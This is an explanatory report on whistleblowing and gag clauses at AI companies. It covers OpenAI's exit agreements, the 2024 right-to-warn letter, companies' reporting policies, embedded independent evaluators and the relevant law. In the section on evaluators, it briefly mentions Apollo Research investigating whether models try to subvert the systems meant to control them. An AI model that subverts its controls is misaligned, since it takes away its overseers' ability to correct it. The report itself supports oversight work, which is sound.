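The final version of the study appeared in 2026 and reported slightly larger effects. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (Upjohn Institute, 2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6%, mainly at firms that already had low ones, which suggests that gag clauses had inflated the ratings of the worst employers most.

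The evidence on official complaints is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by an estimated 26%, but the data didn't allow a comparison between industries. Safety inspections that began with a complaint rose by an estimated 43%, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero and overlapped with the pandemic.

A fall of 0.16 stars is small, and it probably understates the effect of gag clauses on speech in general, because Glassdoor's reviewers were already anonymous and the laws freed them to discuss only unlawful conduct. But Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30% of the effect to news coverage of gag clauses, which peaked around the time the laws passed.

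### Press coverage and working conditions

Talking to a reporter is usually riskier than posting an anonymous review. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that companies received more press coverage after their states weakened nondisclosure clauses related to misconduct. The articles became more negative, and markets reacted to them more strongly, so investors were apparently learning something from them. The increase came mostly from companies with large workforces that were already prominent in the media. OpenAI resembles these companies more in prominence than in size. The economists infer that employees were the sources, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because newspapers often don't reveal who tipped them off.

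Silence may also make employers worse. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved and companies filled vacancies faster after states limited these clauses. *The Costs of Hidden Workplace Harassment* (Karimli, 2024) found that innovation rose after such laws at firms where harassment had been more common. If conditions did improve, the lower Glassdoor ratings reflect more candour rather than worse jobs.

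Gag clauses can also harm the people who sign them. A 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession describes research on a California law that limited secret settlements. Survivors of assault and harassment who had agreed to stay silent reported isolation, difficulty finding work and fear that someone would enforce the agreement.

### Clauses that carry no legal risk

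Some former OpenAI employees could have argued that their gag clauses were invalid. The argument would have encouraged them to speak only if they knew about it and trusted it.

Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested how such terms in leases affect tenants' decisions. She asked 397 Massachusetts residents, recruited online, to imagine that their landlord had ignored a roof leak and it had ruined their television. When the lease correctly stated that the landlord was liable, 2% said they would bear the cost themselves. The share was 16% when the lease didn't mention liability and 23% when it contained a disclaimer that state law makes void. Only about 130 people read each lease, so the gap between 16% and 23% could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for the benefit of stating tenants' rights accurately than for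 the harm of including a void disclaimer.

Her second experiment, with 105 people, gives stronger evidence about void clauses. Participants could search the web and earned a $2 bonus for a correct answer. Only 32% of those with the void disclaimer concluded that the landlord had to pay, compared with 72% of those whose lease was silent. The disclaimer also made people less likely to search online, with 57% doing so, compared with 91% of those with the silent lease.

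Studies of noncompete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor, provide evidence from actual jobs. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used data on 11,500 American workers. Those with noncompetes changed jobs less often, even in states that don't enforce the clauses. This is a correlation, and firms that use noncompetes may differ in other ways. But Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe even clearly void noncompetes are valid, which is a likely reason for the pattern. Telling employees the law only partly solved the problem.

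The best and most recent experiment is in *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026). The researchers worked with an investment firm that offered short-term contracts to about 14,000 freelance recruiters. The contracts were randomly assigned to have no noncompete, a noncompete on page seven, or one on the first page that needed its own signature. The firm had promised the researchers that it would never enforce the clause. Half of the recruiters who opened a contract with the noncompete on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page.

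About four weeks after the recruiters finished the task, a competing firm offered them similar work. At first the noncompete made no detectable difference, even for people who had signed it on page one. After the original firm sent everyone a reminder of their obligations, 39% of those without a noncompete had an open contract with the competitor. Signing the clause on page one lowered that figure by about 12 percentage points, and signing the hidden one lowered it by about 20. The effect was no weaker for recruiters in states where noncompetes are void.

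OpenAI's exit papers resembled that reminder, since many people learned from them about a condition they had overlooked for years. In the same experiment, recruiters whom the firm released early from the noncompete were 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's job than those still waiting to be released. This suggests that a notice like OpenAI's memo of 23 May can change behaviour even if the company never meant to enforce the clause.

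The experiment was about changing jobs, which differs from criticising a former employer. A recruiter is paid for taking new work, but a critic usually gets nothing and may make enemies.

### Employees, rewards and corporate fraud

Former staff matter less if somebody else would have exposed the problem anyway. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 version of the study, they credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission with 6%. *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (Whistleblower Network News, 2010) gave a later figure for employees of 17% of 216 cases, or about 37 frauds.

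Employees exposed more frauds than any other single group, but fewer than one in five. Their true importance could be greater or smaller, because the sample contains only frauds that came to light. It would not include a fraud noticed only by an employee whom a gag clause kept quiet.

The same research found that access to information and the prospect of a reward each made people more likely to speak. Rewards for exposing frauds against the government increased detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. The engineer with $2 million in units, to whom speaking was worth $10,000, would accept at most a 0.5% risk of losing them. A certain reward of $490,000 would raise that limit to 25%. In practice a reward is rarely certain, and if a product launch is unsafe but lawful, the government has no stolen money to recover and share with her.

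### Silence among people who stay

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the idea of organisational silence in a 2000 article. They argued that staff withhold bad news from their superiors when they share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers can create that belief without intending to, for instance by reacting badly to criticism or assuming that they know best. The article proposed this theory but didn't test it.

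Glassdoor's review form has an optional box for advice to management, which provides a partial test. The 2022 version of the study found that reviewers were about 3% more likely to use the box after the state laws, and the published version reports a 6% increase in such advice. Relaxing the clauses seems to have produced slightly more advice for managers as well as more criticism of them. About half of the reviewers still worked for the company they reviewed, and Sockin and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect on current employees' ratings from the effect on former employees' ratings.

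But those current employees had gag clauses themselves, whereas OpenAI's staff saw the nondisparagement clause only when they left. Recruiters ignored a noncompete they had signed until someone reminded them of it, so a clause that staff had never seen probably didn't make them cautious in meetings. A gag on departing employees could still quiet those who stay by hiding why their colleagues left, though nobody seems to have tested this. Employees who don't learn that others shared their doubts may each conclude that they are alone in having them.

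Executives may also misjudge how safe their staff feel. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees, mostly at businesses that use AI rather than develop it. Three in ten employees didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. Those executives could be right about most employees, but they would still be overlooking the three in ten who might have problems to report.

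### Surveys of AI company staff

There is little evidence from inside the AI companies. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for them to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. It reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One insider found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", much as Barnes had described the informal power of AI companies. Interviews like these can show what people fear but not how many fear it, and people with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to campaigners.

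AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may answer questions about barriers to speaking up and how their company handles concerns, without having to name their employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI relies on how it recruits people and on trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It has promised a report. Even a careful survey of volunteers will tend to miss the people most afraid of retaliation, and may also miss those who have never had a concern.

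AIWI has separately documented insiders who spoke up at AI and large technology companies, listing six named people and 16 anonymous cases. The preference for anonymity is consistent with fear of retaliation, but the list gives little indication of how many others stayed silent.

The companies describe their own rules more favourably. Four of them told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that their whistleblowing policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. The policies may well do this, but they can't reassure employees who haven't heard of them. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* points to workplace culture as another obstacle, and its researchers plan a larger survey to check their findings.

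### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

The result most likely to apply to AI researchers is that people react to an apparent threat whether or not it has legal force. The reminder deterred recruiters even though they worked in human resources and probably understood employment contracts better than most people. Being able to afford lawyers may not make AI researchers harder to intimidate, since Nanda had an independent lawyer and still signed a secret nondisparagement clause.

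The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The recruiters were considering work that paid $27 or $62 an hour, while an OpenAI engineer might have had $2 million at stake. The engineer also had less anonymity than a Glassdoor reviewer, because former colleagues on a team of 20 could often guess who had described a particular meeting. Both differences suggest a stronger deterrent. But AI researchers can usually find another well-paid job, and some care enough about the danger to accept the loss, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do.

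The state laws and the fraud cases also differ in subject matter, since they concern unlawful conduct, which a worker can often recognise and report to an agency. But even experts may disagree about whether a risk-related concern points to a real danger.

One missing review barely changes a large employer's average rating, but only two or three people may know about a failed safety test, and the public might never learn of it if a clause silences them. Such small numbers would also make the effect of a clause very hard to measure at OpenAI. If ten of 500 former employees would criticise the company publicly with the clause in force, and lifting it increased that number by 22%, the rise in mentions of harassment on Glassdoor, there would be about two more critics, too few to distinguish from chance.

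## The right-to-warn letter and the answers to its four requests

When the right-to-warn letter appeared on 4 June 2024, OpenAI had already released most of its former staff from their nondisparagement clauses. The signatories wanted much more, because confidentiality agreements still stopped former staff from publishing the evidence behind their criticism. Most of the letter is about that restriction.

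### The argument of 4 June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is short, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could do serious harm, from deeper inequality and manipulation to a loss of control that ends in human extinction. AI companies, governments and other experts have acknowledged such risks.
2. The companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are.
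3. They have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and governance structures of their own design aren't enough to change this.
4. They have only weak duties to share the information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and some of them won't volunteer it.
5. So, as long as governments don't oversee the companies effectively, hardly anyone except their present and past staff can make them answer to the public.
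6. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing their concerns except to the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protections don't solve this, because they focus on illegal activity and nobody yet regulates many of the risks.
7. Some employees also have reason to fear retaliation.
8. AI companies should therefore commit to four principles that would let employees speak.

Step 5 was plausible in 2024. Auditors, industry regulators and the press exposed many of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. But American AI companies had no specialist regulator and no safety auditor with a legal duty to report, so exposing problems depended more on employees.

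Step 6 is a little too strong, since even OpenAI's exit papers let people give information to state and federal agencies. However, an engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful product launch would have struggled to find an agency with a reason to act.

The last step is odd because the letter says the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, yet asks them only for voluntary promises to allow it. They might keep those promises because they need to recruit researchers, many of whom care about safety, and OpenAI had just shown that bad publicity could change its policy within a week. A public promise would also help an employee defend herself if the company later sued her. But a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, so the letter's premises support legislation at least as strongly as they support voluntary commitments.

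### Who signed it

Of the 13 signatories, 11 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda worked there after an earlier job at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees.

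Nobody then employed at OpenAI signed by name. This fits the claim that staff feared retaliation, but it also meant outsiders couldn't check who the six anonymous signatories were or how much they had seen. No one signed as a current employee of Anthropic, Meta or xAI, so the letter is better evidence of discontent at OpenAI than in the industry it addressed.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Their expertise is relevant to whether the dangers are serious, but much less relevant to how OpenAI treated its staff.

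### OpenAI's reply and the complaint about missing details

OpenAI replied the same day. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee.

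OpenAI dates the hotline to April 2024, and VentureBeat noted that the company had announced the committee a week before the letter, so neither was a concession to the signatories. In the sentences reporters quoted, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected any of the four requests. VentureBeat and Platformer did not report a reply from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

Whistleblower advocates welcomed the letter. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* took it as a sign of a chilling effect across the AI industry. Platformer was less impressed, warning that anyone who wanted dramatic allegations would be disappointed. The letter contained none, and Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying Times story was about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also thought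 that letters like this one said little about what safe development would look like in practice.

The signatories could explain the letter's lack of detail by saying that their agreements forbade them to say more, as Platformer acknowledged. That could well be true, but the letter would also lack detail if there were no serious problems to report. Later disclosures are better evidence, and they give the signatories' explanation modest support. Microsoft withdrew its denial, and Saunders testified about weaknesses in OpenAI's security. Both disclosures were more concrete than anything in the letter, though neither revealed a catastrophe.

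Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired that April for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the same day as the letter. In it he argued that AI might soon far exceed human abilities and that this would be dangerous. So a former employee could say a great deal about AI in general, but describing a particular decision at his old company was much riskier. Despite its complaints, Platformer concluded that employees should be able to talk about the risks they were seeing.

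### Criticism without a financial penalty

The signatories first asked companies not to enter into or enforce any agreement that prohibits criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".

The promise about agreements covers both making and enforcing them, because a company that only stopped offering nondisparagement clauses could still enforce the ones people had signed in 2022. The second promise rules out "hindering" economic benefits, which is broader than cancelling them. If OpenAI left an engineer's $2 million in units untouched but kept her out of every tender offer because she had criticised its safety record, it would break that promise.

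A company might object that nobody has defined "risk-related". A manager dismissed for bullying could claim that he was pushed out for caring about safety, and the company might be unable to answer without revealing confidential complaints from his staff. This will sometimes happen, but defamation law would still apply to false accusations, and readers can discount a critic with an obvious grudge. Because readers can't assess criticism they never hear, an overly broad exception for risk-related concerns seems less harmful than one so narrow that people are afraid to use it.

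OpenAI had met most of this request before the letter came out, but it made an exception for mutual agreements and didn't clearly promise never to exclude critics from share sales. Anthropic later put a similar commitment about safety concerns in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have made comparable public commitments.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a revised *Raising Concerns Policy*, which prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It applies to "OpenAI Personnel", meaning employees, agents, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. That definition does not include former employees. The policy mentions them only in its European Union appendix, which extends the protections to former staff and shareholders where EU law requires it.

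A former engineer in San Francisco who lost her place in a share sale after criticising OpenAI would therefore get little help from the policy. Its examples of retaliation, such as demotion and reduced responsibilities, also mostly concern current employees. OpenAI's separate 2024 assurances about equity would help her more.

### An anonymous channel

The second request was for a "verifiably anonymous" process that lets current and former employees take risk-related concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

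A verifiably anonymous process requires more than a promise of secrecy. If an engineer files a complaint through her work account, the company may tell her that nobody will look up her name, but she can't check. An outside system that never collects her name or network address gives her more assurance, especially if independent experts can inspect it. Even then, the content of a report may reveal who wrote it. If only three people saw a safety test fail, an executive who knows nothing else has a one in three chance of guessing who complained.

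OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts oral and written reports at any hour. The company says it can't access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it can send the reporter questions through the line without learning who they are. This addresses a common objection to anonymous reports, that investigators can't ask for missing details. However, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how the system works.

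#### From the Integrity Line to the board

The policy treats AI safety concerns differently from misconduct. If an engineer thinks a model's safeguards are too weak, OpenAI would prefer that she raise this in ordinary research or launch discussions. If that doesn't work or she feels uncomfortable doing so, she can go to the Compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

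So the board hears about the concern only if Compliance or someone further up passes it on. The signatories had asked for a process that reaches the board, which can't correct Compliance's judgement about reports it never receives. Directors can't evaluate every technical disagreement among thousands of staff, which is a practical reason for some filtering. A regular summary of all reports, including the rejected ones, would reduce the problem without giving the directors too much to read.

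OpenAI also writes that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. In the passage on safety concerns, OpenAI sets no such deadlines and promises only that Compliance will follow up and say when the review is over.

The difference could affect how an engineer words her report. If she writes that managers deliberately skipped a test that company policy required, she is alleging misconduct, and OpenAI assigns an investigator. Running a test too weak to detect the danger could be just as dangerous as skipping it, but if she reports that, she is raising a safety concern, and OpenAI reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information.

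#### How outside reviewers rated the policy

In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the first version of its Raising Concerns Policy, a three-page document that asked staff to report suspected misconduct. The 2026 version has 13 pages. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the nonprofit AIWI, called it the most comprehensive policy from any leading AI company and found that it wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the earlier version, but OpenAI said it was already working on a revision.

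AIWI's remaining objections are mostly about power. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to appeal and no stated way to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy doesn't establish how independent Compliance is from executives, or whether the ban on retaliation gives an employee any rights she could enforce in court beyond those she already has by law. OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Its procedures may be better than it describes, but an employee deciding whether to report has to rely on what she can read.

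Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of OpenAI's original policy was public relations, because the company published it after a damaging row over its exit agreements. The timing is suspicious, but a policy meant to protect a company's reputation can still help its staff.

AIWI warns that using internal channels can be risky, citing research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show how risky internal reporting is, because most people probably report internally first. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report internally and 50 go outside, and that 90 of the first group and ten of the second face retaliation. Internal reporters would make up 90% of the cases, but their risk would be about 9.5%, compared with 20% for those who went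 outside. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is still sensible.

#### The other companies

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal routes: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, the company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was not public. Around the end of that year, it published the part on breaches of the scaling policy, but the rules on other kinds of misconduct remained unpublished, according to AIWI.

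An anonymous channel for breaches of a safety policy doesn't help someone who thinks the policy is too weak. If an Anthropic engineer believes a model meets every written requirement and is still too dangerous to release, she has no breach to report. The channel has probably covered fewer concerns since Anthropic loosened the policy in February 2026. She could raise her concern in the forum, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as anonymous.

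Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's general Code of Conduct, which covers contractors as well as employees, lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Google described its investigation timeframes and confidentiality protections in its answers to the institute.

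xAI's reason for secrecy was brief. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), the company said that it had a non-public policy which applied only to its employees. Almost any company could say that, and a job applicant might still want to read the policy before becoming an employee. In January 2026, AIWI reported that neither xAI, Google DeepMind nor Meta had published its policy.

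AIWI thinks these unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. This doesn't quite follow, because Google has had much longer to develop complaint procedures, and they may work well even if outsiders can't read them. But an employee who fears her managers has good reason to want outside experts to examine the rules before she relies on them.

### Open criticism and trade secrets

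Third, the signatories asked companies to support a culture of open criticism. They wanted current and former employees to be free to raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators and independent experts, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

That condition is a large concession. In the announcement accompanying its 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) also distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It said that confidentiality agreements still prohibited current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cited US national security as a reason. The company and its critics hold similar positions on narrowly defined trade secrets.

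They disagree about confidential facts of little use to competitors. An engineer who publishes a method for training models more cheaply gives away a trade secret, but if she reveals that executives launched a model before a safety board had approved it, rivals learn nothing about how to build one. OpenAI could still treat that fact as confidential. It encourages her to raise her concern internally, but it also asks her colleagues to report misconduct, which under its policy includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks."

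Security gives companies a better argument than commercial secrecy does. An engineer who explains exactly how a safeguard fails may teach criminals to get around it. Information about an AI company's defences could also help a foreign government steal its models. An employee may not realise how useful a detail would be to someone who already has related information.

Software security researchers, who have long faced a similar problem, often tell the manufacturer about a flaw first, give it time to produce a fix, and publish the details later. An AI researcher could likewise report that a safeguard failed without publishing the method, and share the details in confidence with regulators or outside experts. This works less well when the company denies the problem, because the withheld details may be her only proof.

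The Information has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. The companies' voluntary policies look less generous if they have also opposed rules that employees could enforce, although a company can reasonably object to the wording of a particular bill.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's culture, apart from its written rules, was fairly open. In the letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, Korbak and colleagues recalled that staff had been able to disagree openly and draw on outside safety organisations. They were in a dispute with the company, so they had little reason to flatter it. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows that many staff were willing to take a collective position on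 AI development. Only four current employees had signed the 2024 letter, all anonymously, but the two texts asked for different things, so the difference in numbers doesn't show that staff had become more courageous. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe another case in which staff pressure worked.

The dismissals may have damaged that culture. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that their coworkers now had to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Clear rules would help staff whichever side is right about the dismissals.

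### Going public after other routes fail

In the fourth and most controversial request, the signatories asked companies not to punish current or former employees for publicly sharing confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accepted that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary. They also said that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if their company has one, but should be free to go public until it does.

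Under this arrangement, a company can keep most disputes out of the newspapers by building a good internal channel. A bad channel risks a leak that the company has promised not to punish. The signatories presumably hoped these incentives would make companies take internal reports seriously.

It is hard to decide who should judge whether a process has failed. Suppose an engineer reports that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and Compliance tells her that senior staff have considered the issue and will launch the model anyway. OpenAI would say the process worked, because the right people made an informed decision. The engineer may think it failed, because the danger remains. The promise is nearly worthless if the company's opinion settles the matter, but if hers does, any employee who loses an argument can publish confidential material.

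The letter doesn't resolve this. A workable version would need an outside judge and a test that an employee could apply in advance. The EU appendix to OpenAI's own policy describes one such test. It explains that EU law may protect a public disclosure in three main situations:

- The person reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in the time the law allows.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
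- She reasonably believes that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

Under this test, a court can decide afterwards whether the engineer's belief was reasonable, so the decision isn't left to her or her employer. She still takes a risk, but a smaller one than if her employer were the judge. The rules cover only possible breaches of EU law, not every risk-related concern. Even so, they make it harder to argue that a company can't operate under a rule like the one the signatories wanted, because OpenAI already has to do so in Europe. It has not extended the same protection to its American staff.

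OpenAI does promise that everyone covered by the policy can report to an outside authority without telling the company first. Its examples include Congress, federal agencies and the California Attorney General, who accepts reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. This meets much of the signatories' demand for access to regulators. Journalists and nonprofits such as METR are not outside authorities in this sense.

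Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the 2026 dismissals exposed the dangers of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch is one of AIWI's leaders, so this opinion and AIWI's policy reviews shouldn't count as two independent judgements. But the basic point is sound, because a company that writes, interprets and enforces its own promise can always find that an employee broke some other rule.

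### The companies compared with the requests

The table is based on the companies' published rules and the reviews of them. A company may do better or worse in practice.

| Company | No gag on risk-related criticism | Anonymous channel | Open criticism | No retaliation for going public with confidential information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Mostly met in 2024, except for mutual agreements | Partly met: anonymous line, but Compliance controls access to the board | Partly met: encourages internal debate, treats media leaks as misconduct | Only in the cases that EU law protects |
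| Anthropic | Met for safety concerns in its scaling policy | Partly met: anonymous for breaches of that policy | Partly met: nondisparagement clauses can't block public safety concerns | No known promise |
| Google DeepMind | No known promise | Google's code lists channels; no public DeepMind policy in late 2025 | Google's code forbids retaliation for concerns raised through its channels | No known promise |
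| xAI | No known promise | Unpublished policy | Unclear | No known promise |
| Meta | No known promise | No published policy in January 2026 | Unclear | No known promise |

The companies have conceded most on the requests that least threaten their confidentiality and control. Letting a former employee express a low opinion of the company reveals nothing confidential, and an internal hotline leaves management in charge of what happens next. Protecting someone who publishes confidential evidence would mean giving up control over whether that evidence becomes public, and no company in the table is known to have promised such protection voluntarily.

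### Outside evaluators as a channel

None of these internal systems gives staff the anonymous route to an independent expert organisation that the signatories requested. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave such organisations internal access, which might have provided that route.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators would examine the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. The company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

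METR could therefore learn much of what an employee might otherwise have had to leak, but it was less free to publish it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

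It is less clear whether an Anthropic employee may raise a concern with METR in confidence. METR's access to documents and staff for a risk assessment doesn't make it a complaints channel, and an employee would want to know whether METR had to tell Anthropic about the conversation. According to AIWI, evaluation organisations seem to be able to use Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. METR could perhaps pass on a concern that way, but the report would go to Anthropic.

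OpenAI's rules are clearer and more restrictive. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo sent six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

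NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's team with a concern, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, unless OpenAI has pre-approved her for such conversations. An engineer who wanted to remain anonymous would probably have to give up her anonymity before she could explain the problem.

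Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This second rule is easier to defend, because an assessor shouldn't publish office gossip as a finding and a company should have a chance to correct mistakes. A pre-approved researcher could still tell Apollo which training records to examine. If Apollo has access to them, it could confirm the problem and publish without relying on her word. She would help most with problems that leave records. If an executive had verbally told her team to ignore a warning, Apollo would probably need OpenAI's confirmation.

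OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't pre-approved, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they could have seen staff tell one another about problems.

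Transluce has a better route to the board. The nonprofit explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would give the Safety and Security Committee a complete, unredacted version of its findings and could take disputes directly to the committee. If a conversation with an employee led Transluce to a serious problem, the directors could read about it even if OpenAI removed the details from the public report. But the six-week pilot covers only selected models and evaluations. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

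An OpenAI employee who contacts one of these organisations on her own initiative may also lack the protection the company gives people who report to public authorities. Its policy on raising concerns defines outside authorities as government bodies, so she could be accused of unauthorised disclosure even if the organisation already had staff in OpenAI's offices.

AIWI offers a limited alternative that no company controls. Through its Third Opinion service, an insider can anonymously ask questions of independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together, without revealing confidential information. A researcher could ask whether a certain kind of test is adequate before deploying a certain kind of model. The experts might be able to tell her whether her worry is reasonable, but they can't inspect the model, and her employer has not agreed to listen to them.

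## What the law forbade in 2024 and what it protects now

An employee whose company has promised her nothing has to rely on the law. No court ruled on OpenAI's exit papers. The company dropped the terms before anyone is known to have challenged them, and the papers required most disputes to go to a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent. Judging whether the papers were legal therefore means comparing each clause with the statutes of the time. California law governed the release, and several federal rules also applied.

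### Equity already earned as payment for a promise

California law mostly supports the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who thought the gag clauses were unenforceable, though the commenter hadn't checked it. Under section 1605 of the state's Civil Code, a benefit counts as consideration only if the person receiving it wasn't already entitled to it. If an engineer already owned her units outright, letting her keep them would not count as consideration for agreeing to a gag clause.

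OpenAI could have answered that she never owned her units outright, because her grant agreement required her to sign a release to keep them. This is a good argument for the waiver of lawsuits but a poor one for the gag clauses, because OpenAI's separation letter described the required release only as a release of claims. If that release alone was enough for her to keep the units, OpenAI gave her nothing in exchange for agreeing to the gag clauses.

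She would still have had to show that the contract lacked consideration, because California presumes that a written contract has it, and OpenAI would have pointed to its right to insist on an "acceptable" form. Even if she had won, she could have regained her freedom to criticise the company but still lost her right to sue it, because under paragraph 18 of the release an invalid clause is removed and the rest stays in force.

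Employees could also have argued that their vested units were wages. California employers can't make staff sign away wages they are owed in order to get paid. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court accepted that restricted stock could be a form of wages, but let the employer keep the shares of a man who had resigned before they vested. Vested units look much more like earned pay, though OpenAI would again have replied that they weren't fully earned until the employee signed.

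The papers had a clearer defect for older staff. Under federal law, a person aged 40 or over can waive age-discrimination claims only in return for something she wasn't already entitled to. She must also have at least 21 days to consider the waiver and seven days to revoke it after signing. OpenAI's form waived these claims, offered only units that had already vested, and expired after seven days. A 45-year-old who signed it could probably still have sued for age discrimination, but the defect wouldn't have released her from the gag clauses.

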